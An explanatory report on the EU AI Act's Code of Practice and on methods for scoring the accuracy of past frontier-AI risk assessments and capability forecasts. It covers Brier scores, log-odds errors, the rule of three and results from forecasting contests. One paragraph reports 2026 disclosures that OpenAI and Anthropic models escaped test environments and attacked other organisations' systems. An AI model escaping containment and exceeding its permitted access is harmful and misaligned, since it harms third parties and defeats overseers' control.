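# How accurate past risk assessments of frontier AI have been, and how far to trust new ones

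## What a systemic risk estimate is and where past accuracy enters

A systemic risk estimate is a developer's judgement of how likely an artificial intelligence (AI) model is to contribute to large-scale harm, and how severe that harm would be. Companies that build the most capable models make these estimates before release and use them to decide whether to release the model. The harms in question, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, have not happened at that point and may never happen. The developer therefore has to act on the estimate before anyone can compare it with the outcome, but can first examine how earlier estimates of the same kind turned out.

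This comparison has a place in EU regulation. Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, companies must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced general-purpose models. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about how they should do this. Independent experts therefore wrote a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online edition of the part on systemic risk. Companies that sign this part promise to keep a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. This margin should reflect uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

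### The basic terms

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm". Under the narrower legal definition, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and has a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Code. A model that could guide a small group through making a dangerous virus poses a systemic risk. A chatbot that gives one person bad diet advice does harm, but the risk is not systemic because a much weaker chatbot could do the same.

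Signatories must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A risk tier, which companies also call a "threshold", is a measurable level, defined mainly by capability, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For biological weapons, a tier might be the ability to guide someone with basic training in biology through every step of producing a known virus. For each risk, the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

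Developers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. One example is a set of questions about failed laboratory procedures, scored against the answers of working virologists. Such tests do not show what the model tends to do outside testing, or what harm would follow if people used it. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) stresses that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

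The score also depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training and computing time. A model may fail a hacking task when given one plain instruction but complete it when given a command line and ten attempts. Signatories commit to elicit at least as well as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed. If they fall short, which is called under-elicitation, the test understates the model's capability.

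Uplift is how much adding a model to other sources, such as the internet, raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. If 20% of novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 30% of a similar group complete it with the internet and the model, the uplift is 10 percentage points. If both groups reach 30%, there is no uplift, even if the model can provide a lot of relevant information.

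The safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between the estimated risk and the highest acceptable risk, to allow for error. For example, a developer that treats a score of 80 on a test as the sign of a new tier could act at 70, because its testers may have missed some of the model's capabilities.

### From a scenario to a decision

A signatory first writes a Framework, a standing document that sets the risk tiers and the safeguards required at each tier. CSET observes that companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but must do so in advance, which should keep them from loosening the standard as a release date approaches. This protection is only partial, because signatories may amend the Framework later if they record what they changed and why.

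For each new model, the company then follows the steps set out in the Future of Life Institute edition. It first writes scenarios of how a harm might come about (Measure 2.2). For example, a graduate student with access to a university laboratory might ask the model how to grow and spread a virus. The company gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and interviews with experts (Measure 3.1), and runs its evaluations (Measure 3.2). It then uses risk modelling (Measure 3.3) to trace the path from the model's answers to the harm, considering whether the student would have found the same instructions elsewhere and which steps would still go wrong in the laboratory.

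Under Measure 3.4, signatories commit to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm, but they can choose the form of the estimate. It can be a single word such as "moderate", a pair of words ("unlikely" for probability, "high" for impact), or a range of percentages for probability with a range of damage in euros for severity. The form affects how much anyone can learn from the estimate afterwards. Events can contradict a range of percentages, at least over many cases, but almost any outcome is compatible with "moderate" unless the company has defined it.

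Under Measure 4.1, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, with the safety margin included. The estimate under Measure 3.4 concerns harm, whereas the tiers under Measure 4.1 are mainly about capability. A company can therefore find a model acceptable because it falls short of a capability level, and may give little weight to the probability of harm. The Code does require the company to justify why staying below the tier keeps the risk acceptable, but that justification can turn out to be wrong.

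If the risk is not acceptable, the company has to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance steps (Measure 4.2).

### What the margin has to cover

Measure 4.1 requires a margin that is appropriate for the risk and that takes account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- The sources of the risk. A model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, for example because users connect it to better tools.
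- The assessment. Testers may have under-elicited the model, or assessments of this kind may have a poor record.
- The safeguards. People may circumvent them or switch them off, and a model may subvert them.

Past accuracy belongs to the second area, but only as an example. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the phrase "historical accuracy of similar assessments" appears in brackets after "e.g.", as an alternative to under-elicitation. A signatory could therefore argue that it has dealt with the uncertainty of its assessment by allowing for weak elicitation alone. The glossary defines a similar *model*, as one with materially similar capabilities, tendencies and uses of tools, but it doesn't define a similar assessment. A company could reasonably use the term for its own earlier reports, other companies' reports on the same risk, or forecasts from outside the industry.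 These choices could give very different records of accuracy.

The Code sets no formula, minimum size or unit for the margin. A company may state it as points on a test, months of expected progress or a factor by which it multiplies a probability. The Code also does not specify what should happen if the record shows that past assessments exaggerated the danger, which would seem to justify a smaller margin. Each company has to work this out in its own framework.

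Before release, the company must give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, a Model Report justifying in detail why the risk is acceptable. The justification must include details of the margin, and the report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). Companies publish only summaries, and only as far as assessing or reducing the risk requires it. CSET criticises this limit because it reduces public scrutiny.

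### Dated estimates and the duty to correct

For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. Unlike most of what a company writes in a risk assessment, this estimate has a date by which it will prove right or wrong. A company whose best model is at the second of four tiers might give an 80% probability that it will pass that tier between mid-2027 and the end of 2028. The estimate can be a range of dates or a full probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and joint forecasts by several companies. The company must also state its assumptions and uncertainties. Once a model passes the tier, anyone with access to the Framework can see how far off the estimate was, but only if the tier was measurable enough for people to agree that a model had passed it.

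Measure 7.6, also in the Future of Life Institute edition, is the other provision that generates evidence about accuracy. Signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. Such grounds include a gain in capability through further training, a serious incident or near miss with the same or a similar model, and developments, such as a better method of testing, which suggest that the original assessment was "materially inaccurate". Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Every update includes a changelog that explains how and why the report changed.

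These changelogs could become a useful but uneven record of errors. A company writes an update when it learns that something was wrong, and it is more likely to learn this if it keeps checking. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that data on how people use a model can complement pre-release tests. An overestimate of danger may never be recorded, because nothing happens that would prompt the company to look again.

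### Legal standing

The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed it as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". This is a weaker legal effect than the "presumption of conformity" that CSET describes.

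Companies that don't sign the Code have the same duties under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) advises them to explain how their measures meet the law, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also ask a company to withdraw or recall a model, but according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission), it prefers to start with technical talks.

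An early case may show how much legal weight a faulty risk assessment carries. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission was planning formal proceedings, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though the Act exempts research activities (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, 4 December 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was studying the replies.

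### The five links of an estimate

A company's conclusion about a model rests on several kinds of judgement. Separating them helps because each can be wrong while the others are right, and evidence about one may be of little use in assessing another.

| Link | What the developer judges | Place in the Code | An example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | When a model will reach the next risk tier | Measure 1.1 | The model arrives a year early and the safeguards are not ready |
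| Capability test | What the present model can do | Measure 3.2 | Testers use weak prompts and miss an ability that users later find |
| Inference to harm | What that ability would change in the world | Measures 3.3 and 3.4 | The model passes a virology exam, but novices who use it still fail in the laboratory |
| Safeguards | How much of the danger filters, refusals and security measures will stop | Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3 | Someone finds a prompt that gets past the filter |
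| Verdict | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Measure 4.1 | The company calls the risk "very low" on evidence that leaves the question open |

The forecast mostly affects timing: it tells a company when to have tests and safeguards ready. The verdict is the company's stated conclusion, and companies sometimes revise it. In between, the links combine roughly by multiplication, which a calculation with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a company expects 10 people a year to attempt an attack with its model's help. It believes that the model raises each person's chance of success by 1 percentage point, and that the safeguards let 10% of these people through. The expected number of additional successful attacks is then

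10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 per year,

or one in a hundred years. Now suppose that the tests understated the uplift, which is really 3 points, and that the safeguards let 30% through. The true figure is 10 × 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.09 per year, nine times the estimate, although neither input was off by more than a factor of three.

Errors can also cancel. If the uplift and the safeguards are as bad as in the second case, but only one person a year makes the attempt, the result is 1 × 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009, very close to the company's first estimate. Someone who checked only the final number would call that estimate accurate and trust the company's next one. But the next one might have the right number of attackers and the same errors in the other two inputs, with nothing to offset them.

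## How to score a past risk assessment

To find out which judgement in an old estimate was wrong, a reviewer has to compare each one with what happened later. This is often impossible because the company worded its judgements too vaguely.

### What makes a claim scorable

A claim is scorable if people who disagree about the risk would still agree, once the date has passed, on whether the claim came true. It needs a defined event, a date, a stated probability or range, and a way to observe the outcome. "There is a 90% chance that our best model will score below 30% on test X at the end of June" meets these conditions, provided that someone runs the test in June and reports the result. "Below 30% on test X by June" can also turn out right or wrong, but it doesn't state how confident the company was, so readers can't tell how much a score of 35% should count against the company's judgment.

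"Very low risk" meets none of the conditions. It doesn't specify which event the company means, over what period, or how probable "very low" is, so it fits almost any outcome, as does the "moderate" that the Code permits.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from one intelligence unit's reports. The unit's analysts usually stated probabilities in numbers as well as words. For example, they judged it "very unlikely" (1/10) that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months. Even so, about 20% of the numeric forecasts had unclear outcomes, typically because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough. In roughly 16% of forecasts, they gave no number and wrote "could" or "might".

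When an assessment calls a risk "very low" without giving a number, readers can't reliably infer one. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople interpret probabilities and prefer to receive them. The average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, whereas the European Commission's guidelines for drug labels use the word only for risks between 0.01% and 0.1%. Specialists in AI risk may agree with each other more closely than laypeople do, but an organisation can remove the doubt by publishing a table that defines its terms. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities of 90–100%, and the European Food Safety Authority uses it for 90–95%. A developer could define "very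 low" in the same way, though it would still have to name the event and the date.

### The size and direction of an error

For quantities such as test scores, the simplest measure is the signed error, which is the outcome minus the estimate. It is positive when the company underestimated the capability or danger. If testers expected a model to score 30% and it scored 50%, the signed error is +20 percentage points.

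Percentage points are misleading near the ends of the scale. A model that solves 10% of tasks instead of the expected 2% is five times as successful as its testers thought, while the difference between 45% and 53% is modest, yet both errors are 8 points. The log-odds scale corrects for this:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

signed error = log-odds(outcome) − log-odds(estimate)

In log-odds, the step from 2% to 10% is −2.20 − (−3.89) = +1.69, and the step from 45% to 53% is 0.12 − (−0.20) = +0.32. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, so an assessor needs to choose a rule for them in advance, such as adding half a success and half a failure to every count.

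The choice of scale can change the conclusion. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. In raw percentages, the gaps between models were about 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU. On the log-odds scale, the gaps on the two tests were nearly equal. Costa warns that this does not make log-odds the only correct scale for scores between 0% and 100%.

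For a time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts), ratios are more useful than differences. If the forecast is two hours and the measurement is eight, the error is +2 doublings. For dates, the error is the estimate minus the outcome, rather than the reverse, because a model that arrives early is more capable than the forecaster expected. If a company expects a model to pass a tier in December and it does so in June, the error is +6 months.

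The average of signed errors shows whether a company tends to overestimate or underestimate risk. It can also hide large mistakes, because errors of +2 and −2 average to zero. A useful record therefore includes the spread of the errors as well as their average.

### Scoring probabilities

Many risk claims concern events that either happen or don't. For these, the usual measure comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau. In its common form for yes-or-no events, the score of one forecast is

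(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible result. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2.) A company that gives a 10% probability to its model passing a risk tier by June scores 0.01 if the model stays below the tier and 0.81 if it passes. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

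Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating a probability they did not believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states f, their expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f = p. Someone who believes a risk is 30% has an expected score of 0.21 if they state 30% and 0.30 if they state 0%.

The Brier score gives forecasters almost no incentive to estimate the probability of rare events accurately. Stating a probability of f when the true probability is p adds only (f − p)² to the expected score, where lower is better. A company that puts a 1% risk at 0.01% understates it a hundredfold, but its expected score worsens by only about 0.0001. A good Brier score on improbable disasters is therefore weak evidence of skill.

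Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, for example, the researchers checked whether about 20% of the outcomes that the crowd had rated at 20% came true. Checking this takes many forecasts. It also isn't enough, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell one case from another. Mandel and Barnes therefore split the average Brier score into three parts:

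average score = variance − discrimination + miscalibration

Variance depends only on how often the events happen overall. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't, and miscalibration measures the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

Suppose a company makes ten forecasts at 20%, and four come true, and ten at 80%, and eight come true. Twelve of the 20 events happened, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Discrimination is 0.04 and miscalibration is 0.02, so the average score is 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22. All of the miscalibration comes from the forecasts at 20%, where events were twice as frequent as the company predicted. A rival that forecast 60% every time would have perfect calibration but a slightly worse score of 0.24, and its forecasts would be useless for deciding which models needed safeguards.

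When a company states ranges, an assessor can count how many outcomes fall inside them. If the company is 80% certain of each of ten ranges, about eight should contain the outcome. If only five do, the ranges were probably too narrow, since this would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the 80% figure were right. It also helps to record whether the misses fall above or below the range, since five misses above it suggest that the company underestimates its models. A company could pass this check with ranges so wide that they exclude almost nothing, so *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* treats informativeness as separate from accuracy and calibration.

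### Missed dangers and false alarms

The Brier score penalises underestimates and overestimates of risk equally. A company gets 0.81 if it gave a 10% probability to a danger that materialised, or 90% to one that did not. But the two errors have different consequences. After missing a danger, a company may release a model without adequate safeguards, while a false alarm wastes money, causes delay and deprives people of useful applications.

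Separate counts make this difference clear. Suppose a company assesses 20 models, and better tests later show that five of them had crossed the threshold for a risk tier.

| | Had passed the tier | Had not passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Company reported "passed" | 3 | 3 false alarms |
| Company reported "not passed" | 2 missed dangers | 12 |

The company was right about 15 of the 20 models. But a company that reported "not passed" every time would also have been right about 15, while missing all five dangerous models. Reporting the two kinds of error separately is more informative. The first company missed two of the five models that had passed the tier (40%) and raised false alarms about three of the other 15 (20%).

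These rates depend on how high a probability must be to count as a prediction that the event will happen. Mandel and Barnes counted any probability above 50%. A developer would want to act on a much smaller probability of an epidemic, so an assessor should score the developer's forecasts using the probability at which it actually acts.

### Warnings that prevent the event

Suppose a company warns that novices could use its model to make a toxin, adds a filter, and then finds no cases of this. Either the filter stopped a real danger or the danger never existed, and the absence of cases doesn't show which. Counting every such warning as a false alarm would make the companies that respond best to danger look the most alarmist.

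A high risk estimate can lead people to take precautions that lower the risk, and a low estimate can make them careless. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes this problem for climate change, pandemics and AI, and recommends conditional predictions, such as "a 10% chance of a serious incident this year without the filter, and 1% with it".

One reader of the essay replied that an unconditional prediction can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for the reaction to it. Suppose the risk is 30% if nobody gives a warning, and falls by half a percentage point for every percentage point in the published estimate. Publishing an estimate of 30% would lower the risk to 15%, making the estimate too high, while publishing 20% would lower the risk to 20%, making the estimate accurate. The reply is sound where reactions are smooth and predictable, but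 the forecaster has to know how people will react. A forecast that already includes the precautions may also weaken the case for taking them. The essay suggests that climate scientists face this dilemma.

Conditional predictions are better suited to scoring, but events test only the predictions whose conditions are met. If a company estimates a 10% risk of misuse for a model without a filter, and then always uses the filter, that estimate can't be checked against what happened. Testers can study the unfiltered model in a controlled setting, which gives evidence about its capability but little about how many people would have tried to misuse it.

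### Long periods without a catastrophe

A record with no catastrophes supports only a weak conclusion. If each release carries the same probability p of catastrophe, independently of the others, the probability of seeing none in n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with the record at the usual 95% level is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without a single death or complication. By the same rule, 30 uneventful AI releases are still consistent with a risk of about 10% per release. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 uneventful releases, and 0.1% would take 3,000.

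The 10% is an upper limit, and the true risk may be far smaller. But the record hardly helps to choose between estimates below that limit. If the risk were 5% per release, the chance of 30 releases without a catastrophe would be 21%. If the risk were 0.1%, the chance would be 97%. The record therefore favours the smaller estimate by a factor of only about 4.5, although the two estimates differ by a factor of 50.

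Even this calculation is generous, because AI releases are neither independent nor alike. Successive models from one company share training methods and safeguards, and the next model is usually more capable than those in the record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any count of zero how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. An AI model released last month has had little time to contribute to a disaster, and if an attacker did use a model, investigators may not find out.

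Assessors can partly avoid this problem by scoring claims about more frequent events, such as a model passing a test or a user bypassing a filter. Each score is evidence about only one step in the estimate.

### Tests and thresholds that change

A forecast may refer to a test that has changed by the time the forecast comes due. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon measurement with version 1.1. Costa compared seven models measured under both versions and found that each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecaster who correctly predicted three further doublings on the old scale would seem to have underestimated progress, because the new scale would show about 3.6.

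The correction is uncertain because so few models were measured under both versions. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion between the versions would take about 31 such models, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of scores. Scores can also change with how testers elicit a model's capabilities, even if the test and the model stay the same.

Risk tiers differ between companies as well as over time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording for cyberattacks, a category that Anthropic had dropped from its policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm to expect, while OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, and pooling the two companies' errors would combine errors about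 capability with errors about expected harm. Companies also often use private tests, so outsiders may be unable to check whether a model has reached a threshold.

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way to measure them, which would make errors easier to compare. But they found too little evidence to set a numerical one for biological weapons.

### Missing probabilities

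Past risk assessments often contain no probability to score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reviewed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria in December 2025 and found that no company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, and none expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

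Capability thresholds were also mostly qualitative. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on setting quantitative ones, and a typical threshold was "meaningful uplift", with no definition of "meaningful". A partial exception is one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself, which is met when a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that get past them.

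Stelling and colleagues assessed only written frameworks, so companies may have numbers in internal documents or in reports on individual models. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that such frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

There is a reasonable case for avoiding numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that numbers can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and that there is little historical data on improbable, severe risks. This is a good argument against a single figure such as 0.3%, but a less convincing one against a wide range such as 0.01% to 1%, which shows the uncertainty and still commits the company to an estimate.

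### How much independent evidence there is

Costa's audit, which covers public evidence up to 12 August 2026, found little material for checking forecasts of AI progress. Many forecasters predict what a model will be able to do from the computing power used to train it. Checking that relationship requires measures of both for the same models, but only seven of the 62 AI systems in Costa's sample had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

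Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a METR time horizon. An error rate calculated from the seven systems with complete data may therefore not apply to the newest closed models, which regulators worry about most.

The measurements also come from few sources. Costa counted 71 quantitative events, mostly benchmark results, and 52 of them (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. That is as concentrated as having about 1.85 sources of equal size. Costa selected the systems and used only public information, so the percentages describe the sample and not all AI research.

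This concentration limits what anyone can conclude from a distribution of past errors. If METR's tasks are easier for models than ordinary work of the same length, all 52 measurements are off in the same direction, and the spread between them won't reveal it. The loss of information can be large even when the errors are only loosely related. If n errors have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their mean is about as informative as the mean of

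n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 52 errors and an invented correlation of 0.2, this gives 52 / 11.2, or between four and five.

Leaving out the unscorable claims can distort the distribution further. Mandel and Barnes checked for this by putting some of their excluded forecasts back in, counting every "could" and "might" as 50%. The average Brier score rose only from 0.074 to 0.097. The check worked because these forecasts were a minority and 50% is a plausible reading of "might". It would not work for AI developers' verdicts, since nobody reads "very low risk" as 50%, and any other number would be the assessor's guess. An error distribution for frontier AI will therefore consist mostly of errors about capabilities and dates. Using it to correct a probability of catastrophe assumes that companies' errors about catastrophes are similar in size to their errors about test scores and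 go in the same direction.

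## Forecasts of when models would reach dangerous capabilities

Forecasts of AI capabilities are the easiest part of a risk estimate to check, because many specify a test and a date. Most public forecasts come from contests, surveys and extrapolated trends, not from developers. Most cover general abilities such as mathematics and programming, and only a few cover abilities that are dangerous in themselves, such as hacking or solving problems in a virology laboratory.

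### Early contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four tests at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. One test was MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by mid-2022. The actual score was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*), an error of +1.94 in log-odds. They had expected scores above 50% for 2025, so AI systems reached that level about three years early.

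The forecasters had some excuses. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, and the 50.3% result came out on the date the forecast was for. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for another forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, and Samotsvety used software without such limits. It gave about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026, four years later, would be above 50.3%. One reader of Steinhardt's article suggested looking at how scores on other tests had changed after their release. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew of such cases would have had reason to give a much wider range.

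On MMLU, the knowledge test, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%, an error of +0.47. Progress on recognising actions in videos was also somewhat faster than they expected. But progress was slower than they expected on a robustness test, in which models classify images subtly altered to fool them. The forecast there was 70.4%. This kind of robustness protects a model against attackers, so underestimating capabilities and overestimating robustness would both have made the future look safer than it was.

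Steinhardt suspected that AI researchers would have done even worse, but none had registered forecasts to compare. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he adds that both he and the experts he had spoken to had underestimated progress.

A larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, gathered forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what then happened in AI:

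| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvements in language models were behind all four surprises, so a forecaster who underestimated those improvements was bound to be wrong four times. The four errors are therefore weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four unrelated errors would be. Still, the superforecasters were further off than the experts on every question, so their good record in geopolitics did not carry over to AI.

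The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or improbable events that did not occur. AI test scores are neither, so these results give only limited support for extrapolating them.

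The Forecasting Research Institute also compared forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore helps little in deciding whose estimate of that risk to trust.

### Five tests at the end of 2025

Forecasters did better a few years later. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, asked 421 people what would happen by the end of that year. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. They expected fast progress, and half thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column applies the log-odds formula to Epoch AI's figures.

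| Test | Task | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
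| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the performance of the code that the model starts with, 1 is the level of human experts, and higher scores are possible. The forecast was only 0.03 too low, although the final score covers five of the seven tasks.

The four log-odds errors average +0.27, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. For a forecast of 50%, an error of +0.27 means an outcome of 57%, and an error of +1.03 means 74%. The forecasts were slightly too low on average, but they could be far off on a single test.

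The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it, so combining the two groups gave a figure close to the actual result.

OSWorld has a different problem, which is that its makers kept changing it. They altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live web data. Epoch AI also first reported the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which alone more than doubled the error, from +0.27 to +0.57.

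Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, the only one of the five benchmarks that tests a plainly dangerous ability. Epoch AI suspects two mistakes, based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Some people thought hacking tasks would be hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep high scores quiet, since a model that hacks well attracts scrutiny. This second group was wrong about what companies would publish, but not necessarily about what models could do. Only the first mistake matters for a developer with access to its own scores.

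Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. Across the five tests, 557 of 684 ranges (81%) did, close to the share expected from well-calibrated forecasters, but the share varied from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 70% on Cybench. The 684 ranges are also much less informative than forecasts of 684 different outcomes would be, because they cover only five outcomes.

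The respondents predicted revenue and public opinion less accurately than test results. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges contained that figure. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

Expecting very fast progress did not reliably make forecasters more accurate. People who thought human-level machines would come by 2030 scored about the same as everyone else. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting rapid change, finished between 10th and 41st out of 413. According to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they did particularly well on Cybench, but two of them overestimated scores on RE-Bench and the third overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Ajeya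 Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on the tests and much too low on revenue.

### OpenAI's risk levels

The same survey contained questions closer to the Code's risk tiers. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, and respondents estimated the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

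| Area | Change | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None: OpenAI dropped the category |

The Brier score for the first three is

(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

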